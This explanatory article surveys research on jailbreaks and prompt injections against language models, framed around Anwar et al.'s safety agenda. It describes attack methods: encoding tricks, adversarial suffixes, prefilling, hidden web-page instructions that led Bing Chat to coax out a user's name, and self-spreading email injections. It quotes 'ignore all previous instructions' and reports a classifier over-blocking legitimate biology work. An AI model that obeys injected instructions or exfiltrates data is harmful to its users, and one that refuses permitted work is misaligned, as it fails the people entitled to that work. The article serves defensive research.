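# Jailbreaks and prompt injections as a foundational challenge for the security of large language models (Anwar et al.)

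## What does the agenda say about jailbreaks and prompt injections?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Companies adapt LLMs into chatbots, coding tools and office software, and limit what the models may do. For example, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and an airline's booking assistant should only handle bookings. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are inputs that defeat these limits. Attackers can often use ordinary text, sometimes as blunt as "ignore all previous instructions", without breaking into a server or altering the model.

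Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, placed these attacks among 18 open problems that stand in the way of safe language models. The paper is a research agenda with more than 200 questions for other researchers. They first posted it in April 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September. More than 35 people contributed. Usman Anwar, then a second-year doctoral student, conceived and led the project, as Anwar's supervisor David Krueger (2024) wrote in a forum post announcing the paper under the same title. The front page lists Javier Rando as a major contributor and Florian Tramèr as an adviser, but it does not show who wrote each section.

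The 18 problems fall into three groups: the scientific understanding of LLMs, the methods for developing and deploying them, and their place in society. Jailbreaks and prompt injections belong to the second group and are covered in section 3.5, which deals with attacks on a finished model. A neighbouring section covers poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

### Three threats with a common form

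Anwar and colleagues find the same pattern in all the attacks in section 3.5. One party trains or prompts a model to restrict what it does, and another gets around the restriction with an input designed for that purpose.

Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a model from an outside AI developer. The developer has already trained the model to refuse harmful requests through safety finetuning, which follows the main round of training ("pretraining"). The company adds a system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user types, with standing instructions to help with company mail and stay out of the personnel folder. The assistant can search the mailbox and send messages, so it is also an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools.

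An employee who persuades this assistant to write malware has jailbroken it, because the employee has bypassed a restriction set by the developer. If the same employee persuades the assistant to quote a colleague's salary letter from the personnel folder, the attack bypasses the company's restriction instead and is a direct prompt injection.

In an indirect prompt injection, the employee is the victim. An outsider sends the company an email that tells the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to a particular address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads that instruction along with everything else and forwards the invoices.

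This last case fits the common form slightly less well, because email assistants normally forward invoices and neither the developer nor the company had forbidden it. The outsider overrides the employee's own request. Training a model to refuse harmful content does little against such an attack, because the content is harmless and the problem is that the instruction comes from an outsider.

### The background in image classification

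Researchers knew this kind of weakness from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels, well before chatbots became common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ output a label $l$ of their own choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l$$

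For every image and network they tested, they found a hard-to-see change that made the network mislabel the image. A well-known network labelled a set of pictures correctly before they were altered, and labelled them all "ostrich" afterward. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

Changes chosen by a search harm a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. Changes roughly a sixteenth of that size, chosen by a search, reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the images altered this way also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

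Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. A linear model scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values. If an attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up or down to match the sign of its weight $w_i$, the score rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Because an image has thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in the score.

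Researchers then settled on rules for the contest. The attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ to the image as long as $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the limit. With $p=\infty$ the norm is simply the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a single formula, which for this set of permitted changes reads:

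$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the network gets the label wrong. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst permitted change, and the outer minimum is the defender's training against that change. In practice, the attacker takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. The formula is appealing because it covers a whole class of attacks at once. If the loss stays low for the worst permitted change, no permitted change will make the network get the label wrong.

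The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the team's strongest attacks, and the team concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". That conclusion looks optimistic nine years later. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. The most robust defended model labels 75.28% of images correctly under attack. It is also less accurate than the best ordinary model on untouched images, at 93.6% compared with 99.5%.

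A perfect score may not be a fair target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses scaling laws to predict a plateau near 90%, and estimates that people level off at about the same point because some permitted changes produce a picture that no longer matches its label. The best defended model is still about 15 points below that plateau, even though the task has only ten classes and limits changes to eight brightness steps.

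### Why text is harder

The first difficulty with text is that attackers have a harder time searching for inputs that work. They can change a pixel's value slightly, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can only be replaced with a different one. Attackers can still use gradients to estimate which substitutions might help, and they have found adversarial suffixes this way, which are strings they append to a request to make the model comply. In 2024, however, Anwar and colleagues judged these attacks much slower and less reliable than gradient-based attacks on images, and not significantly better than attacks made without access to the model's internals.

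That mostly doesn't help the defender, who needs the inner maximum in the formula above both to train against and to check whether the training worked. If nobody can compute the worst input, the defender can only show that a defence stops the attacks people already know.

Jailbreaks also have no natural limit on what the attacker can input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that attacks on image classifiers had such a limit because the correct label depends on the picture. If the attacker swaps a cat for a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so an attack is only meaningful if the picture stays nearly the same. With a jailbreak, the developer never wants the forbidden output to appear, whatever the input, so any string of any length is a legitimate attack, including a role-play, a long conversation or gibberish.

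The attacker's goal is also not well defined. A program can check whether a classifier gave the wrong label, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often have another language model judge whether an output is harmful. People without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work. And a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage may well get harmful text back, but learns nothing new from it.

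This last difficulty affects jailbreaks more than prompt injections, because we can check a log to see whether the email assistant forwarded the invoices. But the outsider can word an attack as freely as a jailbreaker can.

Rando and colleagues also consider the opposing view that text is easier to defend, because a language model only has to withhold certain outputs always, while an image classifier has to be right about every picture. They answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions. A stronger objection is that researchers could have set themselves a bounded problem for text too, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but moved on to the real problem by choosing to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on real systems have value where the harm is clear.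 For scientific progress they prefer narrow, formal problems, because a field that cannot solve those has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

### Seven parts and eleven questions

Anwar and colleagues break the problem into seven parts, numbered 3.5.1 to 3.5.7, and pose eleven questions, 115 to 125. The agenda's project website matches each question to its part:

- Measurement (3.5.1): how can researchers standardise the test of whether an attack succeeded? (115)
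- Attacks that use the model's weights, or "white-box" attacks (3.5.2): how can researchers make them more efficient and reliable? (116)
- Kinds of jailbreak (3.5.3): how do they differ, does resistance to one kind bring resistance to others, and why do attacks carry over between models? (117)
- Inputs other than text (3.5.4): what attacks do they allow, and can a designer secure the model without securing each type of input separately? (118) How do design and training choices affect the outcome? (119)
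- Defences around the model (3.5.5): can engineers build a secure system on a model that is not robust, and what attacks would test it properly? (120)
- Changing course (3.5.6): can a model stop once it has agreed to a harmful request? (121) Can automated search aim at more than an agreeable opening line? (122)
- Ranking the inputs (3.5.7): how can an application's maker keep the system prompt from leaking? (123) How can the system prompt reliably outrank the user's text and text planted in data? (124) Which attacks let someone hijack an application or agent, and does training against them help? (125)

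The image research applies directly to models that accept pictures, because an attacker can adjust pixels continuously, which isn't possible with text. Several studies that Anwar and colleagues cite found gradient attacks on such models easy and effective. The cruder method of writing the jailbreak into the picture also worked against the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images. An outsider targeting the email assistant could put instructions into an attached image, in a colour that the employee would barely notice.

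Anwar and colleagues asked whether it matters how a model that handles both images and text is built. Some developers connect a trained image network to a trained language model, and others train a single model on both kinds of data from the start. The researchers saw no clear reason why either kind of model should escape a problem that computer vision had not solved.

### A continuing cycle, and two places to defend

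Anwar and colleagues ask for better attacks as well as defences, and Questions 116, 120 and 122 are wholly or partly about attacks. They want both because they don't expect robustness to be solved once and for all. They compare it to security research, and describe "a perpetual cycle" in which new attacks and new defences both strengthen the system. A successful attack is typically a symptom of a deeper fault in the model or its safety training, so it helps researchers find the fault, which a defence may then remove or merely conceal.

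The claim doesn't settle whether the cycle makes attacks harder each year or leaves them easy. Rando and colleagues distinguish between the average case and the worst case. They allowed that newer models might hold up better against typical attacks, but judged that resistance to the strongest attacks had barely improved. For the company with the email assistant, the average case matters if its attackers are bored employees, but the worst case matters against an outsider who can try a thousand wordings and needs only one to work.

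Anwar and colleagues seem to think that at least part of the problem can be solved. In question 124, they ask how to ensure that the system prompt reliably takes priority over everything else, which would prevent one family of attacks entirely.

Their other general claim is that a defence can be built into the model or around it. Developers can make the model itself robust, for instance by training the email assistant to ignore instructions that arrive inside a message. Or they can accept that the model can be fooled and add protection outside it. For example, the company could screen incoming mail for planted instructions and check what the assistant is about to send.

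The second route does not have to wait for a fix that image researchers have sought for more than a decade. However, Anwar and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison, who is sceptical of security that rests on complexity because a sufficiently resourceful attacker should in principle get through, and fails only for practical reasons. Rando and colleagues worry that as companies add layers and keep the details secret, outside researchers find it harder to test the resulting systems, which can then look safer than anyone has shown them to be.

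## Why does safety training fail to stop jailbreaks, and do filters do better?

During pretraining, a model learns many languages, file formats, codes and writing styles. Its developer then teaches it to refuse through safety finetuning, which uses a far smaller and narrower set of examples.

Anwar and colleagues sort successful jailbreaks into coverage gaps, persuasion and automated search. To exploit a coverage gap, an attacker writes the request in a rare language or an encoding that the model can read but that the refusal examples didn't include. In persuasion, the attacker keeps the request readable but changes the setting, for instance by assigning the model a persona or using tricks that con artists use on people. In automated search, a program tries many inputs and keeps whichever scores best, which is usually gibberish.

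### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes. The first, "mismatched generalisation", is the coverage gap. The second, "competing objectives", explains most persuasion attacks. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the first two aims. For example, the attacker may ask for a reply that begins with cheerful agreement. The model complies because that opening is harmless in itself, and a refusal would then be a very unlikely continuation.

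They tried 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the two developers' safety tests. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. Control experiments support the idea of competing objectives. Asking GPT-4 to open its answer with an agreeable phrase worked on 22% of requests, while asking it to open with a neutral greeting worked on only 6%. Giving it a set of rules that discouraged refusals worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none.

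The coverage gap was clearest with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests written in Base64, because it could read them but its safety training did not cover them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, mainly because it could not understand the input. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone won't solve the problem, because each new skill needs its own safety training, and because the competition between objectives comes from what developers train for and has little to do with size.

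Part of question 117 is whether resistance to one kind of jailbreak carries over to others, and early evidence from Claude v1.3 suggests that it carries over little. The model refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but combinations of other tricks worked on more than 80% of requests. It even refused a harmless question framed in the same role-play, so training had apparently taught it to avoid a style of prompt.

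Wei and colleagues had no access to either model's training data, so they could confirm their two causes only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a "prominent hypothesis". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the coverage gap and proposes that attacks a model blocks individually can succeed in combination.

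### Searching for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned the agreeable opening into a target for automated search. They looked for a single suffix $s$ that would work on many requests and several models at once:

$$\max_{s} \; \sum_{m}\sum_{j} \log p_m(y_j \mid x_j, s)$$

Here $x_j$ is a harmful request, $y_j$ is an opening that agrees to it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the request, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to that opening. They targeted only the opening because a request has many possible complete answers, and the attacker would have to write one for each request. The opening repeats the request because otherwise a suffix could score well by changing the subject.

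The Llama models of the time had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The search ran for 500 steps and tested 512 candidates at each, for a total of 256,000 evaluations.

Gradients make such a small sample useful, but they are less reliable for text than for images, because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change and replacing a token is a large one. Zou and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then ran the model on a random sample of the shortlist to see which one helped. Even so, a suffix they found using 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model Meta had trained for safety. An earlier method that considered one position at a time reached 35%.

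An attacker also has far more to adjust when a model accepts images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, compared with 20 tokens in the suffix. Zou and colleagues note that earlier attacks on such models often needed to target only the first token of the reply. This bears on question 118, because securing the text input does not secure the image input.

The suffixes also worked on models whose weights the attackers did not have. Zou and colleagues found suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open chatbots, and tested them on commercial models with 388 new requests. At least one of four suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% to Claude 1 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, and counting the best of four attempts raises the success rates. The better of two suffixes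 found using Vicuna alone worked on about 34% of requests to both GPT models and under 3% to Claude 1.

Why the suffixes transfer is less clear. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. The result for PaLM-2 means that can't be the whole explanation, although the attack also got eight tries at each request on PaLM-2. Transfer improved during the first half of the search for suffixes and then declined, while the score on the open models kept improving or levelled off. An attacker who has only open models to practise on can therefore overfit to them.

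### Why the first words matter, and whether models recover

The search needs only an agreeable opening because a model that has started to comply usually continues. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced this to a shortcut in safety training. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model from before safety training normally answered 68.6% of such instructions harmfully. When they began its replies with a short refusal, that share fell to as low as 2.1%, depending on the wording. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

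The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Training can push the product to nearly zero by shrinking the first factor alone, and leave the second almost as high as before. Qi and colleagues compared the models before and after safety training, token by token, and found that they differed mostly at the start of the reply. Ordinary training gives little reason for anything deeper. Human writers don't normally produce replies that begin with bomb instructions and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once never gets corrected for what it would have written later.

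An attacker can exploit this by writing the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Anyone who runs an open model can do it, and some commercial services have offered it as a feature. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

Question 121 is whether a model can change course after such a start. Qi and colleagues trained the same model further on 256 examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal. The five-token attack then succeeded in 2.8% of cases and the 40-token attack in 4.5%. The model lost little general quality, as judges preferred its answers to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The success rate of suffix attacks fell less, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another.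 Shallow training therefore explains a good part, but not all, of their success.

Newer work also points to a qualified yes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety training in stages with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, and the models resisted prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The model's internal state at that marker clearly distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones, and does so more sharply as the reply gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply. So the model still has the information it needs to change course deep into a reply, but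 it may not use that information without prompting.

Recovery only helps when the model can tell that its reply is harmful, so it does little against requests that look innocent or are written in a code that safety training never covered. But it does make automated search harder. If the model's initial agreement no longer leads to a harmful answer, the attacker needs a target that covers more of the reply. Question 122 asks for such targets, which Zou and colleagues had avoided because they are hard to specify for many requests at once.

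### Simple filters

Anwar and colleagues thought that practical protection might come from checks around the model. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a piece of text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

The gibberish suffixes have very high perplexity and normal messages rarely do, so the filter seldom blocks a legitimate user. Having a second model paraphrase the message also works against these attacks, because a suffix depends on its exact tokens and paraphrasing changes them. In late 2023, gradient-based attacks had difficulty getting past either defence. However, a persona attack in fluent English has normal perplexity and keeps its meaning when paraphrased.

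Checking the model's output is more general, since it doesn't matter how the attacker produced the harmful text. Anwar and colleagues called it a very strong baseline, as long as the checker can recognise harm. Wei and colleagues had warned that a filter less capable than the model may miss it, because an attacker can ask for the answer in a code that only the model can read.

### Constitutional Classifiers

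In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a much more ambitious filter at Anthropic. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model without safety training generate example requests and answers for each kind. They translated and reworded the examples, added known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the result. One screens the user's input, and the other scores the reply at every token and can stop it midway.

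To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, although nine contained them for more than six. Many of the best results exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that scored points for their length.

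On a sample of the attackers' prompts, the classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than safety training did. A model with neither protection gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low, probably because attackers had made their questions milder to get past the classifiers.

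The prototype was unusable, though, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But people spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, so those hours don't show how well the cheaper version would resist human attackers.

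In a public challenge in February 2025, however, someone passed all eight levels within six days, after participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total, The Decoder reported. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams among the 339 participants had earned rewards by the end, and one had passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

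Willison objected to the original test because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. Their best attacker got detailed answers to six questions in ten. At that rate, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is about 0.6%. As they acknowledge, this calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard. A real attacker can also reword a failed question or look up the missing step elsewhere. Willison's objection matters most for an expert who lacks only one or two steps.

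### Cheaper classifiers and stronger attackers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in substitute terms that meant nothing without the prompt. These attacks also reduced the model's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and to 49% with another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

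The new design judges the reply together with the prompt, using what they call an exchange classifier. To save money, a cheap check covers all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's own internal activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, where a "high-risk find" is an attack that answers more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

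| System | High-risk finds per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Added computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older input and output classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage classifier with probe | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in cost is clear, but it is not clear that the last step improved security. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. At the rate for the two-stage system without the probe, the same number of attempts would find fewer than two on average, so the lower count could easily be luck.

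No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside it found some for the version without the probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. The results of a bounty programme therefore depend on the effort of the people who join it, and better-equipped attackers may get further.

### Harmless parts and false alarms

Splitting a harmful task into parts is harder to stop when the parts are spread across separate conversations. If an attacker scatters a request through one conversation, the exchange classifier may catch the model reassembling it. If the attacker instead asks innocent-looking questions in different conversations, or of different companies' models, and combines the answers later, no single exchange need contain anything harmful. The attacker must know how to divide the task and combine the answers, which is a bigger obstacle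 for novices than for trained scientists. To stop trained scientists, a filter has to block some of the harmless parts as well.

Anthropic accepted that drawback when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent instead to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that capable attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that the two overlap. Producing a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reported that the over-blocking became a running joke and some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

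On 7 August, Anthropic announced that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier had cut these blocks by about 85%. An average over all traffic can hide such blocks, since most users never ask about biology. Sharma and colleagues had likewise found that false refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than overall. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous content, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the change weakened security.

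Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. For biology researchers, Anthropic plans to rely on trusted access, which depends on checking who is asking as well as what they ask.

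## Why do models obey instructions hidden in data, and can applications be made safe anyway?

Checking the user's identity does not stop an indirect prompt injection, because the user is legitimate. Anwar and colleagues trace the weakness to how a model receives its input. The system prompt, the user's request and the text of an email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and any of those tokens can in principle influence every output token.

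Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into a web form, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by no longer treating what users typed as commands. A language model has no separate channel for commands. Developers tag each piece of text with its source, but the tags are tokens too, and the model has to learn from training to respect them.

### From Bing Chat to browser extensions

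*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and tested it on real products. The main target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers hid instructions in a part of the page that the browser doesn't display. In one test, the instructions told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. It made small talk about the user's work, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Then it offered a link that would send the name to the attacker. The instructions had not mentioned journalism or any method of persuasion.

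Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed in a jailbreak, but it obeyed jailbreaks that came from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues also built mock assistants with access to email, an address book and a memory. A planted email made one of them forward it to the user's contacts, so the attack could spread like a computer worm. Another saved the attacker's instructions in its memory and obeyed them again in a later session. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were less reliable and lost much of their effect in larger programs. The team gave examples without success rates, and the mock assistants were not connected to real accounts, so the work showed that these attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed in practice.

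Later cases involved products with more access. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites a 2025 demonstration in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate the recipient, steal data and turn on a boiler. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome that became known in March 2026. Visiting a malicious page was enough to let an attacker plant instructions and extract data.

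### Training models to rank their inputs

Anwar and colleagues considered tagging text as either instructions or data and training the model never to obey the data, but they were not sure this would generalise reliably. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), published by OpenAI the same month, made the idea more flexible by giving each source a privilege level. The system prompt ranks highest, the user's messages come next, and anything a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, ranks lowest.

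A model that ignored all lower-ranked text would be useless. If the system prompt tells the model to act as a car salesman, it should follow a user's request to answer in Spanish but not a demand to sell a car for $1. To teach a model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked ones. They treated every instruction found in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

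The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust on all of Wallace and colleagues' main tests, by up to 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. Explaining the ranking in the system prompt, without the training, was much less effective. The trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

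OpenAI has since added a rank for application developers between the system prompt and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule formally. Let $B_0$ be all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank $i$, counting from the top:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

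Each instruction narrows the choice of responses, unless it would leave none, in which case the model ignores it. This rule handles direct injection. If the company's prompt forbids quoting from the personnel folder and an employee asks for a colleague's salary letter, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the employee's request.

The planted email is harder to handle because its instruction doesn't conflict with the user's. The assistant can summarise the morning's mail and also forward the invoices, so the rule taken literally would allow both. To block the attacker's instruction, the ranking also needs Wallace and colleagues' assumption that text from tools never counts as an instruction. But employees sometimes want the assistant to act on an email, for example by doing what a customer has asked for.

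Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model kept inventing attacks on it. The trained model resisted 100% of the agent injections in a fixed OpenAI test set, up from 44% before training. They also paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks similar to those used in training, and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. Adding a second copy of the model to check each reply lowered this to 7.1%. These people were trying to break rules about secrets and formats, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often someone could hijack an agent.

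The perfect score on fixed injections is also weaker evidence than it looks. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training. In *PISmith* (2026), a trained attacker reached a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano, against which every fixed attack had failed.

### Whether models track the source of text

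A ranking only works if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. To test this, Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five sources: the system prompt, the user, a tool, the model's reply and the model's private reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

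Next they applied the classifier to real conversations with four open models. They put user-written messages inside the tags for tool output, which is roughly what happens in an indirect injection. Depending on the model, the classifier still gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool output. So the model's internal state depended more on how the text sounded than on its tag.

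This measure also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid one command, to upload a secret file, in web pages under 212 framings. Some framings stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% in the group where it scored highest.

A second attack suggests that style helps cause an attack's success, rather than just correlating with it. Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning in the target model's own style and added it to harmful requests. Three GPT-5 family models complied with 17% to 52% of these requests, but with at most 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. Absurd reasoning worked about as well as plausible reasoning. When another model reworded the fake reasoning but kept the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

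Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar injections by memorising attack patterns, not by reliably recognising where text comes from. The gap between fixed and trained attackers in the OpenAI results is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a model that tracks sources imperfectly. The internal measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may distinguish sources better.

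Extra ranks would not solve this problem, because a model would still have to place each piece of text at the right level. This remains true of the five-level ranking in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Methods listed in *IH-Benchmark* (2026) address the source of the text more directly, for instance by adding a signal for the source to the internal representation of every token. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that if the surrounding software mistakenly puts a privileged tag on untrusted text, a model trained to respect the ranking will give that text more influence.

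### Does training on more attacks help?

Question 125 concerns how well training on attacks protects agents from hijacking. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared agents retrained on two sets of injections. Zorz reported in November 2026, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, that agents retrained on the larger set were easier to hijack than those retrained on the smaller one. This doesn't mean that trained agents did worse than untrained ones.

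He and colleagues ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team then trained separate copies of the model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, or imitation of correct actions. They did the same with Llama-8B, another small model.

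They tested the results on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent work such as banking, travel and office tasks. Each copy faced three attacks that it had not met in training. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
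| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

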